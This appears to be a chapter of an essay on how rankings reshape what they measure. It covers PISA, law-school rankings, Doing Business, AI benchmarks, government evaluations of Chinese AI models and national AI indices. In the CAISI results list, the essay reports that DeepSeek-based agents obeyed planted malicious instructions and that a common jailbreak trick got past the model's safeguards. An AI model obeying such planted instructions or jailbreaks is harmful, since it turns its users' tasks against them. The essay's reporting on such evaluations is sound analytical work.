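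Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has good measures of some of the work. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the case for rewarding the measurable one. This assumes that people will do a reasonable job without a bonus. The theory is about pay, and PISA involves no payments, but a minister or a company may care about a public ranking as much as an employee cares about money.

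Under this theory, popular leaderboards could draw an AI company's staff and computing power away from safety work, because it is easier to score how well a model solves mathematics problems than how safely it will behave in situations nobody has thought of. This could happen even at a company that never trained a model on a test question. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Creating a separate safety team would follow that advice, but it would help only if managers did not cut the team's budget whenever a rival moved ahead on the leaderboard.

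### Rankings that change what they rank

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, staff and professors about the effects of the influential *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools. Their study is the best-known account of reactivity, which they explain by two mechanisms, the self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration.

A self-fulfilling prophecy begins when a school drops a few places in a ranking, perhaps by chance. Some strong applicants then go elsewhere, which lowers the school's average entrance-test score, and that score counts towards the next ranking. The ranking also uses a survey in which academics and lawyers rate schools. Few of them know much about most of the schools on the list, so they tend to rely on earlier ranks.

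Admissions data from 1996 to 2003 support the first part of this account. A school's rank affected both where applicants chose to study and whom the school admitted, so the rankings magnified differences that were small and statistically random. This problem differs from score inflation because the lower-ranked school may really become weaker, and the ranking is then accurate only because it helped to weaken the school.

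Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. One law school may train lawyers for its own region, often in evening classes, while another prepares students for large firms in New York. A ranking presents them as better and worse versions of the same school. Anything the ranking's formula leaves out becomes easy to overlook, and a one-place gap looks meaningful.

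Law schools changed how they spent their time and money. They offered more scholarships to applicants with high test scores, which left less for applicants in financial need, and sent glossy brochures to the people who filled in the survey. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to record their jobs instead of helping students find work. Some schools moved applicants with weak scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count. Others briefly hired their own unemployed graduates so that they would count as employed. *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules on reporting jobs, so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work in a law firm. Sauder described the contest between the ranking and the schools as never-ending.

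Deans have a reason to blame rankings for their own unpopular decisions, so the interviews are weaker evidence than the admissions data. How far the findings apply elsewhere depends on who can act on a ranking. Few families would move to another country because of its PISA rank, so a low-ranked school system will not lose its best pupils as a law school can. AI models are more like law schools, because customers can switch quickly and a company at the top of a leaderboard may attract the money and staff to build a better model. Eriksson and colleagues also stress that benchmarks influence how developers train and adjust their models.

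### When a flawed measure is better than none

Supporters of comparison can reply that without test results, people would still judge schools and AI companies, but by reputation and advertising, which are also easy to manipulate. Testing can also improve the outcome in the divided-effort example if it makes people work harder. Suppose that, without a ranking, the school put in only eight units of effort, split evenly, for a true value of 4. If a ranking raises its effort to ten units, with eight on tested work and two on untested work, the true value rises to 4.24 despite the neglect of untested work. If all ten units go to tested work, however, the value falls to 3.16. The laws of Campbell and Goodhart do not predict which will happen.

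The reply is weaker for safety evaluations, because a misleading pass can be worse than no result. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluations are mainly meant to predict how a system will behave in use, and warns that a flawed one can create false confidence and lead people to use AI where its failures cause harm. A company with no result might have been more cautious. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability. A company could therefore advertise progress on safety when its model had only become more capable, which critics call "safetywashing".

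The corruption argument fails when a test covers the whole goal. If an employer needs someone who can type 60 words a minute, practising for the typing test also prepares an applicant for the job. If a mathematician wants a proof of a particular theorem and a computer can check it, an AI system can pass the check only by producing a valid proof.

Few goals in schooling or AI safety are narrow enough for a test to cover fully. Burden points out that the number of test cases needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If ten cases are enough for one kind of variation, three kinds require 1,000 and six require a million. Any practical test of a general-purpose model will therefore leave out most of what people might ask it to do.

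The argument is also weaker when little depends on the result. Campbell compared election results in Chicago with the census. Officials took elaborate precautions against electoral fraud and very few to protect the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census to make political decisions.

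Pupils get no grade on PISA and most schools are not in the sample, so a teacher has little reason to drill a class for it. But a minister who has promised a better rank has more at stake, and may be able to change what every school in the country teaches.

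## The case that comparison serves those who set it and those who cite it

A minister can gain from a PISA result without changing what any school teaches. He or she can cite a good score to defend current policy, or a bad one to help pass a stalled reform. The OECD gains as well, because governments that argue about their rank have accepted its test as the basis for comparison. This political view does not depend on whether scores are accurate. Its supporters ask who chose what to measure and who uses the results.

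### Choosing what to measure

The American anthropologist Sally Engle Merry made the general argument in *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), a study of human rights indicators. Before anyone can count cases of violence against women, somebody has to decide what counts as violence, and that decision involves a theory of the problem. Readers see the number but rarely the theory. This lets experts with money and data settle political questions in meetings that look purely technical.

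Sotiria Grek made a similar case about PISA in *Governing by Numbers* (2009), using interviews with officials, OECD documents and press reports. The OECD cannot pass laws as the EU can, or attach conditions to loans as the World Bank does. Grek argues that it gained influence over schools by becoming the body that could compare them on a single scale. At the time, PISA took up about 30% of the OECD education directorate's budget.

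PISA tests skills for everyday life instead of any country's curriculum. Grek points out that this seemingly neutral choice favours a practical view of education and neglects aims that are hard to measure, such as artistic talent, a knowledge of history and taking part in democracy. A country whose schools are unusually good at these gets no credit for it.

The European Commission has little legal power over schools, so it found PISA useful. One official told Grek that 50–60% of the data in an EU report on education goals came from the OECD, and another described experts travelling to Finland to find out why its pupils did so well. Grek concludes that PISA made constant comparison part of how Europe governs education, without any new regulation. But the Brussels evidence comes from only two officials, and both had doubts about how far PISA should guide policy. One of them complained that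 Australian, Canadian and American organisations won all the big testing contracts, and wanted European institutes to learn to compete for them.

### Foreign examples as arguments at home

Gita Steiner-Khamsi, a scholar of comparative education, studies what politicians do with such comparisons. She borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's term externalisation for an appeal to the outside world that helps win an argument at home. A minister who wants more testing may persuade few opponents by saying so, but can say instead that the country has fallen behind and that top-ranked countries do things differently. Grek applied the idea to the first rounds of PISA in Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom.

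Finland did extremely well, and its PISA team credited comprehensive schools and teachers' freedom to run their own lessons. Shortly afterwards, the Finnish government increased compulsory study and gave core subjects more weight. These changes slightly reduced the flexibility that foreign visitors were then coming to Finland to learn from.

Germany came about 20th of 32 countries, and its newspapers devoted 687 pages to the results, compared with eight in Finland. Education ministers met in 2002 and proposed common standards and large-scale tests, and Germany introduced its first national tests in core subjects. Grek quotes a German critic, Pongratz, who agreed that the result warranted self-examination but thought it could not by itself justify such frantic reform. A low rank shows that pupils did worse than pupils elsewhere, but it does not show that they need more tests.

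The UK came seventh in the survey in reading, eighth in mathematics and fourth in science. Tony Blair, then prime minister, told Parliament that the country should be very proud, while the press ignored the wide gap between rich and poor pupils. An education official in England saw no effect on policy and called the results "more of an affirmation that we were on the right track". The same survey reassured Scottish officials, although their policies were nearly the opposite of England's, which had a great deal of national testing while Scotland had none.

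Germany is the hardest of the three cases for the political view. Grek's account does not establish what German ministers wanted before the results came out, so PISA may have changed their minds or may only have weakened their opponents. The political view also becomes impossible to refute if reform after a bad score, reform after a good score and no reform all count in its favour. A fairer test needs a case in which a country's rank supports one policy but its government finds another more politically convenient.

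Florian Waldow, a German education researcher, studied how the German press wrote about top scorers in the PISA school tests. Journalists treated Finland as a model, but when Shanghai took first place in the 2009 round, they mostly presented it as a warning about drill and pressure on children. If rank decided whom people admire, Shanghai should have been at least as popular as Finland. Waldow argues that people project onto foreign schools what they already believe about good and bad ones. Newspapers do not make policy, and their coverage doesn't show whether borrowed policies work, but it is better evidence that comparison serves those who cite it than a minister's praise for a good score.

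Countries' stated reasons for joining are harder to interpret. All the officials in Kijima and Lipscy's survey named comparison as a key reason, which could mean they wanted information or status. An English official told Grek that countries outside the OECD join because they want to be compared with the leading economies, and a Scottish one spoke of "putting Scotland on the map". Steiner-Khamsi likewise argues that taking part tells an international audience that a country shares the reform agenda. A government can send that signal before any scores come out. One that wanted to look modern might also expand its secondary schools at about the same time, which could account for some of the early rise in enrolment that Kijima and Lipscy attribute to the tests.

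### Who controls the AI benchmarks

In AI, the companies that compete on a test may also pay for it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. OpenAI funded it, and the two agreed to keep this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly on its FrontierMath score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This does not prove that the score was wrong, but rival companies and the public could not allow for the connection.

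Branford and Kraft are more concerned with influence that involves no misconduct. Anyone can publish a benchmark, but a few well-funded universities and companies produce most of the ones that others adopt. Kraft and two colleagues had earlier examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had too many questions about men and about Western places. Training data is expensive, so developers have little reason to pay for material about regions that the popular tests leave out. Researchers who work on less widely spoken languages then get little notice for their results, however good they are.

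Branford and Kraft describe this as oppression in the sense used by the philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose forms of oppression include exploitation, marginalisation and powerlessness. The word seems too strong for a well-paid researcher who has to report a score on somebody else's test. It better fits the poorly paid workers who write and label test questions with no say over what the questions are for. Branford and Kraft also classify the injustice as avoidable, meaning that nobody designed the system to do harm, but powerful companies could change it and have not. Their argument is mainly philosophical, and they do not measure how much any benchmark has redirected research.

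Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the incentive into an economic model. They suppose that a company can spend effort ℓ on influencing how much a question counts:

new weight = original weight + λ × ℓ × a

Here λ is how open the benchmark's designers are to influence, and a indicates whether the question favours that company. The company spends more on influence when λ is higher or when more money and reputation depend on the score.

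Suppose that company A's model scores 80 in coding and 60 in science, and company B's scores 60 and 80. With equal weights they tie at 70. If coding counts for 60% of the total, A wins 72 to 68. Nobody has leaked a question or misreported an answer, so a search for cheating would find nothing. Esposito and Zhang think that influence more often comes from deciding which abilities to include and when to retire a test that has become inconvenient.

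Esposito and Zhang also explain why interested parties pay for benchmarks. A good benchmark is useful to regulators, customers and rival researchers, but whoever builds it captures only part of that value. Companies therefore spend too little on independent tests and have more reason to build flattering ones. This follows from the model's assumptions, and the paper's data do not test it. The data cover what experts earn on micro1, a platform that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. Esposito and Zhang suggest that such experts may be underpaid for their value to society, a conclusion that would benefit micro1.

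### The Network's new name

Governments also compete to decide what everyone will measure. In December 2025, the Network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation, and science", which describes a method rather than a goal. A government can join in measuring AI without accepting that AI is especially dangerous, or that companies should slow down if a test goes badly. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

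The United States is open about what it wants from the Network, where it is represented by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. When NIST announced the Network's list of agreed practices, it wrote that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, and for sound measurement science. NIST added that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks.

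If that is right, one member arrived with a draft and the others agreed to much of it. This is an ordinary way to gain influence in a standards body, and the others may have agreed because the draft was good. NIST also had a reason to exaggerate America's part in the result for readers in Washington. The list includes open questions as well as agreed practices, which suggests the members did not accept everything proposed. The new name is better evidence of what the governments were willing to say together than of any change in how their institutes test models.

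### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are a more direct test of the political view, because the measurer has an announced interest in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish what it found. The first report, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gave these main results:

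- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.
- The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, against 8% for the American models.
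- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, drew the political conclusion in the same release, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security figures support a warning about those DeepSeek models but not about foreign AI in general, because CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company. The choice of topics mattered too, since CAISI measured how often models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, while its summary mentions no matching test for the American government's.

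An evaluator with a stake in the result can still be right, and later reports contain findings that did not suit Washington. In December 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading American models overall but narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one mathematics test. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the earlier finding on cost. In July NIST (2026) described GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download), as potentially harder to hijack than the other such models it had tested.

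CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI reached this figure with a simpler version of PISA's item-response method, treating models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. The scores show that the result still depended heavily on which benchmarks it had chosen.

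| Benchmark | Subject | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |
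| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek's model was ahead on four of the nine tests, including all three in mathematics. On CAISI's overall scale, which gave each of five subjects equal weight, Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving a given task. Someone who chose mostly mathematics tests could truthfully report that the two models were level. CAISI has a good argument for its selection because some of its tests were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on them. But CAISI built PortBench itself and kept it private, so outsiders cannot use it to check the result.

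CAISI contrasted its estimate of an eight-month lag with DeepSeek's own scores, which seemed to put V4 only about two months behind. But DeepSeek conceded a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which also cited estimates of about seven months. The disagreement was over a few months, and everyone agreed that the Americans were ahead.

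### A Chinese-led assessment of 24 countries

China also helps set measures. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, graded 24 governments, including those of China and the United States, on how ready they were to manage the risks of advanced AI. Its report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), had contributors from several continents, but the writing group came from Chinese universities, a Beijing safety institute and the conference itself.

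The assessors asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to grade 22 indicators in five tiers, from S at the top to D, and grouped the indicators under six dimensions:

- laws, standards and the public bodies behind them
- safety research and the testing of models
- checks on whether companies keep their safety commitments
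- spotting risks early and dealing with incidents
- who is responsible for AI agents, open models and supply chains
- cooperation between countries and the sharing of expertise

The World Internet Conference insists that its evaluation is not a ranking. It gives no country an overall score and lists countries alphabetically within income groups. This removes the single number that makes PISA headlines easy to write, but a journalist could still quickly make a league table by counting each country's S grades.

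The indicator for evaluation benchmarks and datasets rewards influence abroad. A country can reach tier S only if foreign institutions have used one of its benchmarks or datasets to evaluate models, so a country with excellent, well-maintained tests that nobody abroad has adopted can get no higher than A. Foreign use may be a sign of quality, but it also reflects language, money and reputation. The Beijing institute in the writing group has its own safety benchmark, so any use of it abroad would count in China's favour.

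Other choices fit a self-serving reading less well. For several questions about international cooperation, the assessors looked at the membership and announcements of the network of AI safety institutes, to which China does not belong. They also found that high-income countries were better prepared overall than upper-middle-income ones, the group that includes China. A framework designed only to flatter Beijing would probably have included neither. The assessors' outlook is easier to see in the top tier for controlling deployment, which requires governments to have approval, licensing or filing rules for high-risk or advanced systems. A government that prefers to leave release decisions to companies cannot reach that tier, even if those companies behave well.

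### Negotiated measures and rival measurers

Defenders of comparison reply that no single body imposes these measures. Governments sit on PISA's board and comment on its drafts, and the Network's ten members must agree on what they publish. Negotiation should make it harder for one country to write the rules for its own benefit. But it protects only the countries that take part, and China has no vote on how the Network recommends testing Chinese models. Even among members, some bring far more expertise than others.

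Competition between evaluators may be the better safeguard. One Commission official whom Grek interviewed wanted to read PISA alongside TIMSS, the rival IEA's test, instead of treating either as final. In AI, DeepSeek's admission of a lag made CAISI's conclusion more believable, because DeepSeek had good reason to deny it. CAISI now presents a developer's own results beside its findings, so readers can see where they differ.

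Britain has joined some of this testing. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Moonshot's new model completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The two institutes stated that the simulated network had no active defenders and that their overall estimate of Kimi K3's ability came from a single benchmark. A second government's involvement makes careless or dishonest work less likely. But Britain is an American ally, and a joint report is a weaker check than a separate test by an institute with no stake in the race.

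Competing evaluators also give politicians more numbers to choose from. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by a record-low 6% in June 2026 (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These figures sound far more favourable to China than a lag of eight months, but they can be consistent with it. If the leading score on a test rises by four points in eight months, a country that is eight months behind trails by four points. An official in Washington can therefore cite the lag in months while one in Beijing cites the gap in points, without either saying anything false.

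## Do rankings change what governments do?

A minister who credits a reform to PISA may have wanted it for years, so speeches are poor evidence that a ranking changed anything. Better evidence comes from comparing countries with similar results and checking what each government was already planning when the results arrived.

### Germany and the United States

The OECD published the first PISA results in December 2001. German pupils scored 490 in mathematics and 484 in reading, while American pupils scored 493 in mathematics and 504 in reading. Neither country was near the top in either subject.

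Germany changed a great deal over the next five years:

- In December 2001, within days of the results, the education ministers of the 16 German states agreed on seven areas for action.
- In 2003 the federal government offered the states €4 billion to expand all-day schools. Most German children had been going home at lunchtime.
- In December 2003 the ministers adopted the first national standards for what pupils should know by about the age of 16, and they added standards for primary schools in 2004.
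- In 2004 the states founded an institute in Berlin to turn the standards into tests.
- In 2006 the ministers agreed on a national strategy for monitoring schools, with regular comparative tests.

Schleicher still cites Germany as a country that turned the "wake-up call" of 2001 into far-reaching reform. PISA probably did make the reforms faster and larger, but the change had begun earlier. German pupils had already done poorly in an IEA test in the mid-1990s, and in 1997 the ministers agreed to take part regularly in international comparisons. Some of them evidently suspected a problem before PISA confirmed it. Still, the states had guarded their independence over schools for decades, and it is hard to believe they would have accepted national standards so quickly without the public alarm.

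In the United States, President George W. Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act in January 2002, a month after the OECD published its first PISA results. The act required states to test pupils every year in reading and mathematics. Bush had proposed it a year earlier, and Congress had nearly finished it before the results came out, so a simple count of the reforms that followed PISA would be misleading if it included the act. The American results led to no comparable national programme.

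PISA results caused plenty of worry in the United States, but the policy response was muted, or at least slow. Chalkbeat's *U.S. moves up in PISA test score rankings* (2026) recalls the delegations to Finland, the books by journalists and researchers, and President Obama's complaints about the country's results. The Common Core, a set of school standards that most states adopted from 2010, also drew on the standards of high-scoring countries.

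One possible explanation is that Washington has little control over schools. *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (Sawchuk, 2026) contrasts the central curricula of many other countries with the American system, which is mostly run by states and school districts. But Germany's states run its schools too, so federalism cannot be the whole explanation.

The political scientists Kerstin Martens and Dennis Niemann argue that a ranking affects policy when a country considers the subject vital and the result contradicts how it sees itself. Many Germans had assumed their schools were among the best in the world. Americans had been hearing that theirs were failing since at least 1983, when a government commission published *A Nation at Risk*, so a mediocre score did not surprise them. The argument also fits the trafficking study by Kelley and Simmons, in which a first bad rating made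 a new law more likely.

Two countries are too few to settle the matter. Simon Breakspear's *The Policy Impact of PISA*, a 2012 OECD working paper, concluded from a survey of national practices that the results had influenced reform in most participating countries. Such a survey can record what officials attribute to PISA, but not what they would have done without it. Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, found that the 2006 round had an "enormous impact on the education policy debate", though a debate can end without any change to schools.

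### Australia's top-five law

Australia went further than most countries by writing a target rank in PISA, a test with no legal force, into law. In September 2012 Julia Gillard, then prime minister, announced that the country should be among the top five by 2025. The *Australian Education Act 2013* made this the first of several national targets, covering reading, mathematics and science. It also defined a "highly equitable" school system as one in which family background has little bearing on results, as measured by PISA.

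The target imposed no duty on anyone, though. It appeared among the objects of the Act, which describe the law's purpose, and no school or state would lose money if Australia missed the top five. In practice, the Act introduced a new way to fund schools according to need. A government-commissioned review led by the businessman David Gonski had recommended that model before Gillard announced the target. The review cited Australia's falling PISA scores, so the test may have helped make the case for more money, but the target came too late to have done so.

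A later government dropped the goal. The *Australian Education Amendment Act 2017* repealed the whole list of targets and added new objects that don't mention rankings. In *Australian Education Amendment Bill 2017*, a briefing for members of parliament, Harrington (2017) reports that the official reason was to simplify the objects and align them with long-term national goals. The change was due to take effect on 1 January 2018, so the target was law for about four years and was removed seven years before its deadline.

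Its replacement was vaguer. In the Council of Australian Governments' *National School Reform Agreement*, which ran from 2019 to 2023, the federal and state governments aimed for a system "considered to be" of high quality and high equity by international standards. They also agreed to track the shares of pupils at the top and bottom PISA levels, which are better measures than a rank because they depend only on how Australian pupils do. But the agreement states that federal funding does not depend on meeting any of its targets.

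By the original deadline, Australia was well short of the top five. ACER, using a narrower count, ranked it tenth in science, tenth in reading and sixteenth in mathematics, while SBS News ranked it eleventh, eleventh and seventeenth. Seven school systems scored significantly higher than Australia in all three subjects.

The day after the PISA results came out, Australia's education minister, Jason Clare, announced reforms in all three subjects, including more use of phonics, and pointed to England's rise in the rankings, according to SBS News. The policy was probably older, since a national reading policy takes more than a day to design, but PISA may have determined when it was announced and supplied the argument for it.

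### Climbing while standing still

Between 2022 and 2025, Australia's score fell by seven points in reading and nine in mathematics. By ACER's count, it still moved up two places in reading and one in mathematics, because other countries' scores fell further.

The United States is a clearer case, because its mathematics rank rose seven places between 2022 and 2025 while its score fell two points, too little to be statistically meaningful. In 2022 it scored 465 and came 34th, according to IBTimes UK's *Federal Test Data Shows US Students Are Still Behind Pre-Pandemic Levels*. In 2025 it scored 463, according to Tennessee Firefly's *U.S. PISA Scores Near Historic Lows, but Declining Less Than Peers* (2026), and came 27th, according to Sawchuk. Over the same three years the OECD average fell from 472 to 463, so American pupils went from seven points below average to level with it. In *‘Parents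 see themselves more as a client of the school’* (2026), the Associated Press's Sharon Lurye makes the same point about American ranks in general, noting that the country's reading and mathematics scores were its lowest since PISA began.

Even the standstill is uncertain, because too few American schools and pupils took part to meet PISA's standards. The OECD calculated that, in the most extreme cases, the missing schools could have shifted the results by about 15% of a standard deviation and the missing pupils by about 16%. Each shift would be about 15 points on PISA's original scale, in either direction, which is several times the usual gap between neighbours in the table. The OECD could not rule out bias or determine its direction.

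A government that aims for a rank can therefore reach it without its pupils learning more, or miss it even as its schools improve. Although the United States rose in the rankings, Linda McMahon, the education secretary, said the results confirmed "a decade of stagnation" and a widening gap between strong and weak pupils, and called for more school choice. Her administration already supported school choice, so she seems to be using PISA in the way Steiner-Khamsi describes, as a foreign comparison to support a domestic plan.

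### Doing Business

The strongest evidence that rankings change policy comes from outside education. In 2003 the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, began publishing *Doing Business*, an annual comparison of business regulation. It soon added an overall ranking, which eventually covered 190 economies. The Bank's researchers asked local lawyers and accountants how many steps and days, and how much money, a hypothetical standard company would need for tasks such as registering, getting a building permit or enforcing a contract.

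The World Bank's Doing Business ranking was much easier to act on than PISA. A government that wanted a better score for starting a company could abolish a fee or merge two forms and see the result the following year. Many governments set up committees to work through the indicators, and some leaders set targets. In May 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered Russia to rise from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. It had reached 28th by the last edition.

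In a 2019 paper on the ranking, Kelley, Simmons and fellow political scientist Rush Doshi found that governments responded to being ranked in public and chose reforms strategically to improve their position. They also ran an experiment in which professional investors judged a country's prospects partly by its rank. This gave governments a practical reason to care, since a finance minister could reasonably hope that a better rank would bring in money even if the underlying rules mattered little to investors.

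India was one of their main cases. Narendra Modi's government, which took office in 2014, wanted to reach the top 50, and officials from several ministries worked on it for years with advice from the Bank. India rose from 142nd in the edition published in autumn 2014 to 63rd in the one published in 2019. Some of this work followed the Bank's indicators so closely that it would be hard to explain without the ranking.

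The Bank's measurements for India covered only Mumbai and Delhi, so a reform in those two cities could lift the whole country's rank. In 2015, Modi's government also began ranking India's own states on business reforms, which spread the pressure to places the Bank did not measure. However, when the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the official times in *Doing Business* with what companies in many countries reported, they found almost no relationship. Companies often got their permits far faster than the rules implied, and two firms in the same country could have completely different experiences. A government could therefore make a real change to its laws that had little effect in practice.

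Governments also put pressure on the Bank. In 2020 it suspended *Doing Business* after staff raised concerns about the data, and an internal review found irregularities in the figures for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The edition published in 2017 had ranked China 78th instead of 85th, the correct position. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank, reported in September 2021 that senior managers had pressed staff to find ways to raise China's score. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. WilmerHale's report named Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and by 2021 head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). She denied wrongdoing and kept her job. The Bank closed *Doing Business* in September 2021. Its successor, *Business Ready*, scores countries by topic but gives no overall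 rank.

People took such risks over seven places near the middle of a list of 190, which suggests how much governments had come to care about the ranking. The episode also exposes a weakness in the theory that a ranking works because the body behind it is credible. As a ranking becomes more influential, governments can gain more by pressuring the people who produce it, and a body that depends on those governments for money is badly placed to resist.

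### National goals for AI rank

Governments have started to set similar goals for AI. The Turkish government's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021) listed seven high-level objectives for 2025. One was to rank among the top 20 countries "in international AI indices", though the strategy did not specify which indices. Others were to raise AI's contribution to GDP to 5% and employment in the field to 50,000 people.

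Turkey came 53rd of 195 countries in the 2025 edition of Oxford Insights' index, according to Turkish Minute's *Erdoğan sets new AI goals as previous strategy commitments remain unfulfilled*. Oxford Insights praised the country's digital foundations but noted that it had not yet fulfilled commitments in its strategy. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then launched a plan for 2026 to 2030, with at least $10 billion of mostly private investment in infrastructure and AI training for 5 million people. He gave no final account of the old targets, and missing a target rank evidently did little political harm.

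The ranking goal does not explain why Turkey had a strategy at all. The strategy cites a measure in the president's programme for 2021 and an earlier national development plan as its origins, and it mentions that other countries were writing strategies too. The top-20 target is last on its list of objectives and could have been an afterthought.

Other governments treat AI rankings in much the same way. Malaysia's national AI plan names the country's positions in them, and Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Cambodia have publicised their rises. These examples are good evidence that officials think a high rank impresses somebody, perhaps investors or voters. They tell us little about whether rankings change policy, because a government can publicise a rise it did nothing to cause.

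### Why the AI indices disagree

An AI index is a composite, which means its authors combine many indicators into one score. They usually put each indicator on a common scale first, for example from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest, and then take a weighted average:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a country's result on one indicator and each w is that indicator's weight, with the weights summing to 1. The choice of indicators and weights can affect a country's score as much as anything the country does. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares the best-known indices, which differ widely in purpose and coverage.

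| Index | Countries | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights) | 195 | Whether a government could put AI to use in public services |
| AI Preparedness Index (IMF) | 174 | Whether an economy and its workers could adapt to AI |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Up to 138 | Whether AI policy protects human rights |
| Global AI Index (Tortoise Media) | 83 | AI companies, talent and investment |
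| AGILE Index | 40 | How well a country governs AI |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (Stanford) | 36 | Research, notable models and the AI industry |

Levy Yeyati measured agreement between indices by the correlation of their scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means the scores are unrelated. The average correlation across four of these indices and a broader OECD index of digital development was 0.47. At that level, one index accounts for only about 22% of the variation in another. The IMF and Oxford Insights indices agreed closely, at 0.93, as did the Tortoise and Stanford indices, at 0.88. Including the AGILE and Responsible AI indices lowered the average to 0.33.

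These averages somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The OECD's digital index, which Levy Yeyati acknowledges is not about AI, had a correlation of only 0.05 with Tortoise's, and the indices cover different countries and years. But even on innovation and research, which six of the seven indices try to measure, the average correlation was just 0.58.

India has ranked in the top three of Stanford's tool and 27th in another index, and Levy Yeyati found 61 places between its best and worst positions across the seven indices. Much of the gap comes from size. Stanford's headline ranking relies heavily on national totals, such as research output, and India has more than 1.4 billion people. A country of 1.4 billion would produce 28 times as many AI papers as a country of 5 million, even if the smaller country produced ten times as many per person. An index that measures how well a government can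 deliver digital services, or how easily workers could retrain, doesn't reward a large population in this way, and India's lower average income and uneven public services reduce its score.

A gap of 61 places also sounds more dramatic than it is, because the lists differ in length. A table of 36 countries has no position below 36th, so a position of 60th or 70th can only come from one of the longer lists.

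These disagreements should weaken the pressure on governments. *Doing Business* worked partly because it had no real rival, so a country that fell in it could not easily point to another ranking, as a government with a poor AI rank usually can. A country could also meet a target like Turkey's in one index and miss it in another, as Estonia would have when it came fifth in the IMF's index and 32nd in Tortoise's.

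Levy Yeyati worries about the opposite problem, that governments already "invest for the index" by publishing glossy strategies, chasing patents and opening showcase institutions. Many indices do reward a country for simply having an AI strategy, which takes little effort to write. But the paper offers little evidence of governments' motives. For example, Levy Yeyati writes that the United Arab Emirates hired foreign talent to rise in the rankings, but a country that wanted an AI industry would do the same. Levy Yeyati also has an alternative index to promote, which would adapt its measures to each country's circumstances.

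The OECD published its own composite, the OECD.AI Index, in February 2026. It combines indicators the organisation already collected with new ones. The OECD's announcement mentions no ranking, which leaves the emphasis on each country's own record. But journalists could turn any comparable scores into a league table, as they could with the World Internet Conference's grades.

### South Korea's contest

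Tests of AI models can affect government decisions more directly than country rankings do. In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models and gave them computing power, data and other support. The ministry wanted models that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones, and it planned to eliminate teams at regular intervals.

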